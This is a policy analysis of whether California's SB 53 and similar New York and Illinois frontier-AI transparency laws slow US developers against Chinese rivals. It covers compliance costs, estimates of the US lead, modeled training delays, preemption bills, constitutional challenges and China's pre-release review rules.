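Compliance work can delay development even when it takes a small share of researchers' time. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and releases four new models a year, and ten researchers each spend two weeks on the transparency report for each model. The reports would take 80 weeks of work a year, less than 0.2% of the researchers' total time if each works 48 weeks a year. But if the next training run had to wait for those ten people, it would start two weeks late. A sensible company would have other staff write most of the report, so the researchers would mainly need to check it.

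A late report could also delay a release, but only if it is the last thing to be finished, since no agency has to read it before the release. Even then, the delays don't add up. If every release slips by a week while the researchers work on the next model, each model comes out only a week later than it would have, no matter how many came before it.

A late release also does little to slow research, because the model already exists and the company's own staff can use it. The company loses customers in the meantime, which matters more in the kind of race David Sacks described, where the winner is the country whose platform most developers build on. But a week's delay in releasing one of several leading American models seems unlikely to send many developers to a Chinese one.

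The effect of companies' fear of the law is harder to measure. A policy analyst writing for the Chamber of Progress, quoted by Semafor, complained that SB 53 creates "a compliance minefield without clear standards." This could well make a company's lawyers nervous, which can delay a release even when the company has done nothing wrong. But the maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million, which a company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in about every 53 minutes. Penalties can add up, and a lawsuit by the attorney general would be bad publicity, but the law's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith covers honest mistakes. A cautious company seems more likely to write a vaguer framework than to train or release models more slowly.

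OpenAI's comparison with CEQA, California's environmental review law, is the closest this debate has to evidence from another industry, and it shows that duties that look mild can have large effects. CEQA can delay construction so much because a public agency must finish its review before approving a project, and opponents can then sue to block the approval. But SB 53 doesn't require frontier developers to get approval. Only the attorney general can seek the civil penalties, and although an employee can sue over retaliation, the suit doesn't stop a release. The comparison would be much more apt if California added a licensing step or let private groups sue to block a model.

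### The security work that did cause delays

OpenAI said its new safeguards delayed research, which seems to support the case against these laws. The safeguards took "substantial engineering work," according to the company, and use a meaningful amount of computation. OpenAI also paused some internal work on its Astra model until it had stronger security controls, because it believed the model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself.

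These burdens could affect a race, since the computation comes from the same supply that OpenAI uses for research. But SB 53 didn't cause them. OpenAI tightened its controls after the Hugging Face hack, and it would have had strong reasons to do so even in a state with no AI law. SB 53 doesn't yet require the monitoring that OpenAI built.

The costs of disclosure and security aren't entirely separate, because once a company writes an expensive safeguard such as monitoring into its framework, it has to keep paying for it or publicly change the framework. If California makes that monitoring mandatory, its cost will become a compliance cost, and the $10 million a year figure will be much too low.

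Some compliance spending also protects the US lead by making model weights harder for Chinese companies to steal. Security work that delays a developer may therefore preserve more of the lead than the delay loses.

### How far ahead the United States is

Whether a delay of a few days or weeks matters depends on the size of the US lead over China, which researchers measure either in months or as a difference in test scores. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index and measures how many months Chinese models take to match American ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) does something similar for hacking ability in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), but it compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, with closed ones. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so this comparison gives an imperfect estimate of the gap between the two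 countries.

Other estimates compare scores. Caixin Global (2026) reported a figure from Stanford's annual AI Index, and ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives one from the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence. The state-owned newspaper China Daily published another in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The latest scores come from a ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis, which 祁 (2026) discusses in a Chinese-language article, *美国大模型为何再度领先？*

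| Source | Period | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Chinese and US models, general ability | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 for most of 2025 |
| Stanford, in Caixin Global | April 2026 | Top Chinese and US models | 2.7% |
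| Bloomberg Intelligence, in ChinaTechNews.com | June 2026 | Chinese and US models | 6%, down from 9% in May |
| China Daily | October 2026 | Top Chinese and US models | About 3% |
| Artificial Analysis, in 祁 | December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro | 65 points against 47 |

A large gap in test scores can correspond to a lag of only a few months. In July, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 32.2% on hacking tests on which the top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). One of the tests measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In the same month, AISI put the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months. A 44-point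 gap could open up in so short a time because US models had made some very large jumps that spring.

The measured gap also depends on the test. Artificial Analysis revised its ranking in late October, adding harder software and science tasks. The Kimi model that had ranked fourth in the world fell well down the list, and the highest-ranked Chinese model is now twelfth. Qi thinks the new version is fairer because it tests whether a model can finish long, difficult jobs by itself. If he is right, the gaps of 3% or 6% earlier in the year were small partly because the old tests left the leading models little room to pull ahead.

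Even estimates in months depend on how the lag is defined. Models come out weeks or months apart and rarely have exactly the same score, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* An analyst can compare a Chinese model with the US model that scores just above or just below it, or fit smooth curves to all the results and measure the distance between them. Comparing individual models will overstate or understate the lag, and scaling01 prefers the curves.

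Most recent estimates put the US lead over China at between four and twelve months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says US developers are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) says the gap could be up to nine months and points to export controls and a crackdown on distillation. AISI found in December that the gap in hacking ability had stayed roughly the same. On three new tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, performed about as well as a Claude model from June.

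Seven months seems a reasonable middle estimate of the gap between US and Chinese models, but it could easily be off by two or three months. None of these measurements is precise enough to detect a few days lost to paperwork. SB 53 was in force throughout 2026, while the gap in test scores first narrowed and then looked wide again on the new Artificial Analysis tests, but neither change is evidence for or against an effect of the law.

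### What a six-week training delay does to the lead

Anthropic recently chose to slow its own development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes AI legislation and describes some steps Anthropic had taken on its own. It had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" for a race this close (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

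A six-week delay would be a serious loss if all of it came off the US lead. It would shorten a seven-month lead by about a fifth and a four-month lead by about a third.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the real effect is far smaller. In its model, the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Two to three days is about 1% of a seven-month lead.

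The difference is so large because Anthropic's staff can keep running experiments and improving existing models during the delay, so the training run should start with better methods than it would have had in November. The delay might also have set Anthropic back less than it appears to. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time refining the resulting models anyway.

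The group's model estimates when AI will reach certain milestones as it does more of the work of improving AI. Lifland defines two of these milestones. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" is as good at AI research as the best humans and can automate it completely. A "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" can automate nearly all white-collar work. The group also modeled a different kind of slowdown, in which a developer must wait before using each new model for its own research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate how much this would delay superintelligence.

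| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities: 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for research | Full automation of AI research: 2 weeks; nearly all white-collar work: 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence: 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence: 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
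| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research: 2 months; nearly all white-collar work: 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

In this model, a two-week wait slows development much more than a six-week delay to training, because the wait applies to every new AI system and each system helps build the next. Developers would repeatedly have to work with a slightly older assistant. Gould and Bostock still consider the effect modest, since the older assistant is only slightly worse.

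These numbers are rough. Lifland describes the waiting-period figures as medians of wide distributions, and both analyses use the same underlying model, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The AI Futures Project also wants a much longer slowdown than Anthropic has offered, and a small estimate helps its case. But it has no obvious reason to understate the burden of transparency laws, and nobody designed the model for that purpose.

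The model doesn't estimate the gap between the United States and China either. A US delay would shorten the American lead by the same amount only if Chinese progress continued at the same pace, and some of that progress depends on American models. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capabilities into those built with domestic chips, talent and data and those derived from the United States, for example through distillation, smuggled chips or espionage. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) argues that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and worse methods to steal. If a third of Chinese progress depended on American progress, a US delay of nine days would shorten the lead by only about six days. If American companies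 succeed in blocking distillation, that share will fall and each delay will shorten the lead by more.

The modeling suggests that, for transparency laws, when a duty applies matters more than how much paperwork it requires. If a compliance problem held up a training run for a week while research continued, scaling down the six-week estimate in proportion would give a delay of 8 to 12 hours. It is hard to see how the present laws would cause even a week's holdup, since none of them requires a developer to file a risk assessment before it starts training.

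A requirement that kept researchers from using a new model could slow development more. Amodei's proposals include a risk assessment each time a developer starts training a new frontier model or using one internally. If that assessment took a week and staff couldn't use the model until it was done, the delay would be about 18 days, or roughly 9% of a seven-month lead, based on scaling down Gould and Bostock's estimate for a 14-day wait. Under SB 53, staff can start using the model at once, and the developer must submit a summary of any risk assessments later.

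## Several state laws or one national standard

Even if one disclosure law costs a developer very little, fifty different ones could cost a lot. The *patchwork claim* is that many conflicting state rules hurt American companies, while Chinese companies avoid this problem because they answer to one national government. Sacks and Omaar both made versions of this argument.

Congress could end the patchwork of state laws by copying SB 53 into federal law and barring the states from adding to it. Developers would then have the same duties under one set of rules, so the patchwork claim is not an objection to transparency itself. Anyone who opposes all disclosure laws has to show that even one would be too burdensome, and there is little evidence for that. Some free-market thinkers accept the duties. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency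 "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

### How far the three laws differ

Most of the state AI laws counted in this debate deal with something other than frontier transparency. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) wrote in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, a September post for Andreessen Horowitz, that states had proposed more than 1,000 AI laws that year. Many such laws deal with particular uses of AI, such as chatbots that impersonate licensed professionals. Only California, New York and Illinois have frontier transparency laws. If all three repealed them, companies would still face nearly as many different state AI laws.

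The three laws share their main definitions and differ mostly on deadlines, audits, ownership statements, whistleblowers and fines. None of them forbids anything that another requires, so a company can obey all three by following the strictest rule on each point. It would report incidents within 72 hours, hire an auditor as Illinois requires, and run a whistleblower channel as California requires. It could use the same framework and transparency reports for all three laws.

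Having three laws still causes some duplication. A company that sends its internal-use summaries every three months will make 12 filings a year instead of four, though it can presumably send the same text to each state. From 2028, a company that breaks a commitment in its framework could also, in principle, be fined in each state, up to a total of $3 million for a first violation and $7 million for a repeat. These burdens are real, but they are small for a company with billions in revenue.

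The shorter deadline may be more of a nuisance, because a company with only 72 hours may have to file while its engineers are still working out what happened. A single federal law with a 72-hour deadline would cause the same trouble.

Lawyers who advise AI companies disagree about how similar the three state laws are. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "substantially harmonized" and a "de facto national compliance standard." DLA Piper (2026) finds them very similar apart from the Illinois audits. But the law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, calls New York's law "another unique state standard," citing its 72-hour deadline as an example. That deadline is 12 days shorter than California's, but the difference doesn't seem enough to create a serious patchwork when the two laws use the same definitions and require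 the same documents.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares six state bills, the European Union's code for AI developers, the safety commitments that 20 AI companies signed in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine would have developers write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess their models' risks and take steps to reduce them. The European code covers more models and more kinds of harm than the state laws do, so a company that sells in Europe already has to deal with a bigger difference in rules than any among the three states.

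CSIS attributes the similarity partly to the same few companies, academics and advocacy groups taking part in most of the negotiations. It also suggests a "lock-in effect," in which New York and Massachusetts lawmakers moved their own bills toward California's mild version once it had passed.

State requirements could still diverge. New York's new office can write rules, which Cooley warns may introduce further differences. A pending Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, would cover developers based on their spending on computing, with thresholds of $5 million and $100 million, and would require outside audits. If it passed unchanged, companies would face a second definition of who has to comply. CSIS thinks Michigan may drop these provisions, as New York dropped similar ones. It is reasonable to worry that future laws will create a patchwork, though the claim is weak as a description of current ones.

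### Accepting a federal report

California's law already offers a partial remedy. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's, even if it doesn't require reports to the state. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard, and doing so counts as compliance in California. If the developer fails to meet that standard, it violates SB 53. Cal OES must withdraw the designation if the federal standard weakens.

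New York has a similar provision, but according to Cooley, developers that use it must send the state copies of their federal reports.

SB 53 lets a federal standard replace only its incident-reporting duties, which is much less than Lehane asked for in his 2025 letter to Newsom. A developer would still have to publish its framework and transparency reports in California. Congress has not yet passed an incident-reporting law for frontier AI that Cal OES could designate.

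SB 53 also makes it easier to align its definitions with federal ones. When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the thresholds each year, it must follow any federal definition that is consistent with the law's purposes. The law also states that it does not apply where federal law preempts (overrides) it, although the U.S. Constitution would have the same effect without that clause.

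### The interstate-commerce argument

Perault and Ramaswamy argue that some state AI laws are unconstitutional even if Congress does nothing. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between the states, and courts have inferred from this a limit on what states may do. Under this doctrine, the *dormant Commerce Clause*, a state may not discriminate against businesses from other states. It also may not impose burdens on interstate commerce that are "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefits, a test called Pike balancing after a 1970 case. Some courts also strike down state laws that control business done entirely outside the state.

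The RAISE Act was one of Perault and Ramaswamy's main examples. A company in Seattle might train its model there, sign no contracts in New York, and still come under the law because someone else used the model in a New York service. It would then have to publish information about safety decisions its staff made in Washington State. Perault and Ramaswamy say small companies would have the hardest time because they can't easily keep a model out of one state or pass the cost of complying on to customers.

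They wrote this before Governor Hochul's amendments. The final law spares startups the heavier duties, which removes much of the argument about small companies.

The best answer to the rest comes from a case that Perault and Ramaswamy themselves describe. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, although most affected farmers were in other states. Farmers could change all their barns, change only some, or stop selling in California. The Court held that the cost of complying wasn't enough on its own to make the law unconstitutional, at least where farmers could pass some of it on to consumers.

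Four justices disagreed, citing among other things a 9.2% price increase that came to $290–348 million. The frontier laws probably cost the industry far less, about $50–80 million a year on the assumptions used earlier, so even the dissenters might accept their cost.

The comparison with pork is imperfect because a farmer can raise some pigs for California and the rest for everyone else, but a developer can't publish a safety framework that only New Yorkers can read. Publishing a document nationally costs no more than publishing it in one state, though, which makes this difference less important. A bigger difficulty is that Pike balancing weighs a law's burdens against its *local* benefits. If disclosure makes a pandemic or a major cyberattack less likely, most of the people it protects live outside the state that passed the law, and a court might give their protection little weight.

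In 2025, a federal appeals court struck down a Minnesota law because it controlled the price of insulin in sales between companies in other states. The frontier laws don't set the terms of any sales. New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. California's has no such limit in its text, but Cooley notes that California courts generally presume that state laws don't reach beyond the state's borders. Since most leading developers are based in California, its law is the hardest of the three to challenge as regulating business elsewhere.

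Free speech may be a better ground for a lawsuit. Perault and Ramaswamy note that the federal appeals court covering California has ruled against comparable disclosure laws for social media companies, and according to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the federal government could challenge the RAISE Act as "compelled speech." SB 53 mostly makes companies disclose facts about their own tests and procedures, which courts tend to allow. But a safety framework also contains opinions about how much risk is too much, so it's hard to predict how a court would rule.

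### The executive order and the lawsuits

President Trump's order of December 11, 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), tells the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and the Commerce Department to evaluate those laws. It also limits some federal funding, including money for broadband, for states whose AI laws conflict with federal policy.

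More surprisingly, the order also starts a process for developing federal reporting and disclosure standards for AI models, according to BillTrack50's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. A national disclosure rule is therefore one possible replacement for the patchwork of state laws under the administration's main document opposing it.

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the task force on January 9, 2026. Her memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), gives it the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws that conflict with the order. It can argue that a state law interferes with interstate commerce in a way the Constitution forbids, that federal rules already in place preempt it, or that it is illegal on some other ground. The preemption argument looks weak against SB 53, because no federal regulation yet covers the same subject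 and a president can't override a state law by executive order alone.

In April, the department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's SB24-205, which deals with discrimination by AI systems that help make decisions about mortgages, college admissions, jobs and similar matters. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the law violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it requires companies to prevent unintended differences between racial groups or between the sexes, yet allows some discrimination meant to increase diversity. One official also said that such laws threaten national and economic security. SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain no comparable rules on discrimination, so a win in Colorado on these grounds would do little to threaten them.

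As of early December, the task force doesn't appear to have sued over any of the three frontier laws. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) said in August that it was not yet clear whether anyone would challenge them under the order. The lack of a suit doesn't show that the laws are constitutional, and the department may be waiting for Congress, or for New York's and Illinois's laws to take effect. But the administration has had 11 months to ask a court to block SB 53, and it would have had a strong reason to do so if it thought the law was making America lose the race with China.

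### What Congress might put in their place

In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws and dropped it. The main proposals of 2026 would replace state laws with federal duties.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the draft would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models." The ban would almost certainly cover SB 53. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that the draft calls for audits of the biggest laboratories twice a year.

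In July, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would go further than disclosure, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that safety advocates thought Anthropic's bill was weaker than the main bill already in Congress.

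| Proposal | Effect on state laws | What it would do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June | Blocks state laws on model development for three years | Disclosure of catastrophic risks; audits twice a year |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Uniform national standards, meant to avoid a state patchwork | Model cards, risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, varying with the developer's size |
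| Senate negotiators' draft, September | Overrides state AI laws | Duty to design products to prevent catastrophic risks; government could block unsafe models, and companies could challenge this in court |
| Anthropic's leaked bill, October | Overrides some state laws; Anthropic promised to rewrite this wording | Evaluators need no license; government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk |

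Both House proposals would require more of developers than California does because they include audits. The Great American AI Act would require audits twice as often as Illinois does. Companies would save the cost of duplicate filings but could easily spend more than that on auditors. The bills are therefore poorly suited to helping American developers outpace Chinese ones by cutting their compliance work. They make more sense as an attempt to give companies one predictable set of rules.

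State legislation has given Congress examples to copy. CSIS notes that the Great American AI Act's section on frontier models uses the same main elements as the state bills. The Act also borrows a system of independent verification organizations from new laws in Virginia and Connecticut.

Preemption is risky for supporters of transparency if the federal law is weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that SB 53 is too hard to update and that federal agencies should be able to set binding safety standards. If Congress copied SB 53 and shut the states out, only Congress could fix its gaps, and Congress is slow. There could also be two years without a working disclosure law if the state laws stopped applying on the day the federal law passed and an agency then took that long to write its rules. Lawmakers could avoid this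 by keeping the state duties in force until the federal ones begin.

None of the proposals has become law. Both sides attacked the Great American AI Act draft. House Democrats rejected it within hours of its release, according to Tech Times. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI." Cruz canceled a committee session on AI before the August recess, and the Senate negotiators had published no text by mid-September. By the end of that month, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterms was a modest one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

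Democrats then won both chambers. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith et al., 2026) predicts that the patchwork will survive but says a federal standard and tougher oversight are possible. Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so their sponsors will have to start again. Democrats will probably want strong federal duties in return for giving up the state laws. They already have plans, and Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes one that the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee has proposed for catastrophic risks. President Trump can still veto whatever they pass. Meanwhile, New York's law and the first parts of Illinois's take effect on January 1.

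### Heavier intervention from Washington

While fighting state disclosure laws, the Trump administration began to intervene much more directly in the release of AI models. The change followed Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to give its Mythos model only to selected organizations. Mythos could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. According to CSIS, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was considering an order that would allow such models to be released only "after they've been proven safe."

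President Trump's June order was milder. It set up a voluntary framework under which companies give the government access to a model before release, up to 30 days ahead according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation also agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

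On June 12, the government used export controls to bar anyone who wasn't a US citizen from using two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. Lawfare reports that Anthropic had to withdraw both and restored them on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice, although the June order says it creates no licensing requirement.

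Anthropic lost 19 days of sales of its two most advanced models because of a sudden export directive. SB 53 can't cause a delay like that, because no official has to approve a release. A company can also plan years ahead for a 72-hour reporting deadline, but not for a sudden directive.

The administration could defend both positions. Export controls are meant to keep dangerous capabilities from foreign rivals, so a delay that serves this purpose may help the United States against China even if it costs an American company money. A disclosure law does not provide that protection. Officials can also say that they intervene only in the few cases where a model threatens national security, while state laws burden every large developer all the time.

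This view is coherent, but it's hard to combine with the stronger versions of the China-competition objection. If the government will take two leading models off the market for nearly three weeks, it can't believe that every small delay to an American company risks losing the race. It also can't easily treat catastrophic risk as a "purely speculative suspicion," as its leaked 2025 draft order did. So even in the administration's own view, the benefit *B* of dealing with such risks is no longer close to zero.

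The federal framework is also a poor substitute for the state laws. It concerns access to models before release, so Cal OES probably couldn't accept it in place of incident reports. It also doesn't require developers to tell the public anything. In early November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that officials wouldn't disclose how the framework worked.

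## Chinese developers under US state law and under Chinese law

The third premise of the China-competition objection is that Chinese developers face no comparable burdens. That is true only if they escape the state laws and their own government regulates them lightly. They probably escape most of the state laws for now, mainly because they train their models with less computing power. But China requires them to pass a government review before they offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, and none of the three state laws requires such a review.

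### Whether the state laws reach foreign companies

In his 2025 letter, Lehane predicted that Chinese companies wouldn't obey state laws, which is a separate question from whether the laws apply to them. SB 53 has no exemption for foreign companies. According to an analysis on JD Supra, which publishes law firms' commentary, California will probably apply SB 53 to companies that sell AI products in the state, as it does with other laws. New York's law covers models that operate even partly in the state, wherever the developer is.

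Chinese models already have customers in California. Airbnb's chief executive said in 2025 that the company was using Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, and the coding startup Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi, according to Fortune (2026). In mid-July, the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose among models, all came from Chinese companies. DoorDash gives some of its lower-level work to Kimi, according to an earlier Fortune article (2026). Airbnb, Cursor and DoorDash are all based in San Francisco. Alibaba and Moonshot seem unlikely to fall outside these laws just because they are located in China, though no court has ruled on the question.

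### The computing threshold

The threshold of 10^26 training operations excludes far more. A common way to estimate a model's training computation is to multiply three numbers: six operations, the parameters the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word), and the tokens in its training data. DeepSeek (2026), in its model card for V4, gives 49 billion active parameters for the larger version. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks AI hardware and models, lists more than 32 trillion training tokens. That gives:

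6 × 49 billion × 32 trillion ≈ 9.4 × 10^24 operations

This is less than a tenth of the threshold. The figure excludes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which the laws also count, but to reach the threshold those stages would have to use more than nine times as much computation as the original training, which is very unlikely.

The model page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 104 billion active parameters. A model of that size would need about 160 trillion training tokens, five times DeepSeek's figure, to cross the threshold through pretraining alone. Kimi K3 is therefore probably below the threshold too, though the size of its training set is unknown.

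Alibaba and ByteDance easily pass the $500 million revenue test, which counts all of a company's businesses. DeepSeek's revenue is unclear, but its founder also controls the hedge fund High-Flyer, whose income would count under the laws' rule on affiliates. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms at about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined, but that figure doesn't show whether Moonshot alone earns $500 million.

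| Company | More than 10^26 operations? | More than $500 million in revenue? | In use in California or New York? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Unknown | Yes | Yes |
| ByteDance | Unknown | Yes | Unclear for its leading models |
| DeepSeek | Almost certainly not for V4 | Unknown | Probably, through downloads and its online service |
| Moonshot | Probably not for Kimi K3; unknown for K3.1 Pro | Unknown | Yes |

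Alibaba has no duties under these laws if all its models are below the computing threshold, however much it earns from shopping and cloud services.

Chinese developers use less computation largely because they have fewer chips. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, quoted in Fortune, said the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute." It would be odd to call the resulting exemption an advantage, since most Chinese developers would presumably accept the paperwork if they could have more chips.

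The exemption may not last, because a large Chinese company could cross the threshold by putting enough of its chips into one training run. A cluster of 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips, running at 40% of its top speed, could perform 10^26 operations in about 14 weeks. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers alone brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China through 2025, though many different owners presumably share them. SB 53 would apply to the company as soon as it started a run that it intended to take past the threshold.

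Some Chinese models that deserve scrutiny may also fall below the computing threshold. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that SB 53 would not cover DeepSeek's latest models, even though US government testers had found them far more vulnerable than similar American models to hijacking and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules). A distillation clause in New York's original bill might have covered some Chinese models, but lawmakers dropped it. They could still lower the computing threshold. DeepSeek V4 would be roughly at a threshold of 10^25 operations.

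### Models that anyone can download

Most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026). Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, hosts more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models.

The state laws still apply to a developer that publishes its model's weights. California and New York both define deployment to include making a model available for copying or modification, so a developer that posts a frontier model online owes a transparency report. But the incident reporting rules work badly for published models. A company in San Francisco can run a downloaded model on its own servers without the developer knowing. If the model then carries out a cyberattack, the developer may not find out, and its reporting deadline starts only when it learns of the attack.

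A US company running a Chinese developer's model is much better placed than the developer to notice harm, but it has no duty to report it. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that companies that only use, license, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers under the RAISE Act. The duty falls on the developer in China, which may never hear of the harm.

American developers that publish weights create the same problem, so this isn't special treatment for China. Lawmakers could narrow the gap by requiring reports from the cloud companies that host powerful models, because a state can more easily enforce its laws against those companies. But they are mostly American, so this would add to the burden that opponents already complain about.

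### Fining a company in Hangzhou

If Alibaba or DeepSeek, both based in Hangzhou, trained a model above the threshold and published no framework, California's attorney general could sue. The attorney general would have to persuade a court that it had authority over the company, and then collect a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Chinese courts would probably not help an American state collect it. Alibaba has sold cloud services in the United States, so it has much more to lose there than a laboratory that only posts weights online.

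New York's ban on operating without an ownership statement gives the state a little more leverage. A company that fails to file one faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, and the attorney general can separately seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York would have just as much trouble as California collecting the money from China. A privately held company must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or has done so in the past five years, and some Chinese companies may not want to give those names to an American regulator. Cooley notes that New York must publish a list of the developers that file, so after the law takes effect in January, anyone will be able to check whether Chinese companies are on it.

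No Chinese company appears to have published a framework under SB 53. This doesn't show that any has broken the law, because perhaps none has trained a model above the threshold. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are confidential, so the public wouldn't know if a Chinese company had sent one to Cal OES.

DeepSeek's model card for V4 gives the release date, the type of output, the intended uses and the license, which is much of what SB 53 requires of a smaller frontier developer. The card has no assessment of catastrophic risk, and DeepSeek would have to add a summary of one if it counted as a large frontier developer.

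The card's headings also closely match the documentation form that the European Union offers developers of general-purpose models, so DeepSeek may well have written the card for European regulators. If so, Chinese companies will sometimes complete a foreign government's paperwork to keep access to its market, although listing a model's parameters is much easier than testing whether the model can help someone make a weapon.

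Lehane was therefore mostly right about the practical effect. The state laws bind the leading American developers and, for now, have little effect on the Chinese ones. Chinese companies avoid the compliance cost, which is perhaps $10 million a year for a large developer on the assumptions used earlier.

### What China requires before release

China has had binding rules for generative AI since August 2023. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes the main one, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. A provider must register its model and pass a security assessment before release if the model has "public opinion or social mobilization capabilities," which in practice covers most chatbots for the general public. The provider must show that the model upholds "core socialist values," doesn't discriminate,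 respects people's rights and is reasonably transparent and reliable.

GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard from April 2025, sets out tests for these aims. It covers 31 kinds of risk, from forbidden content to unfair business practices, and applies to everything from collecting training data to monitoring the finished service. A 2024 predecessor called for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and acceptable answers to at least 90% of those sampled. The new standard is officially voluntary, but a company that needs the regulator's approval has a strong reason to follow it.

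This duty is much heavier than any in SB 53, because the regulator can keep a service off the market and the review can take months.

However, the review has a large gap because the Interim Measures apply only to companies that offer a service to the public in mainland China. A developer can train a model, let its own researchers use it and offer it only to foreign customers without passing the assessment. Delaying a public release does little to slow research in China or the United States, so the review is probably a bigger burden on Chinese companies' sales at home than on their progress. Critics who count launch delays as a competitive loss for American companies should do the same for Chinese companies.

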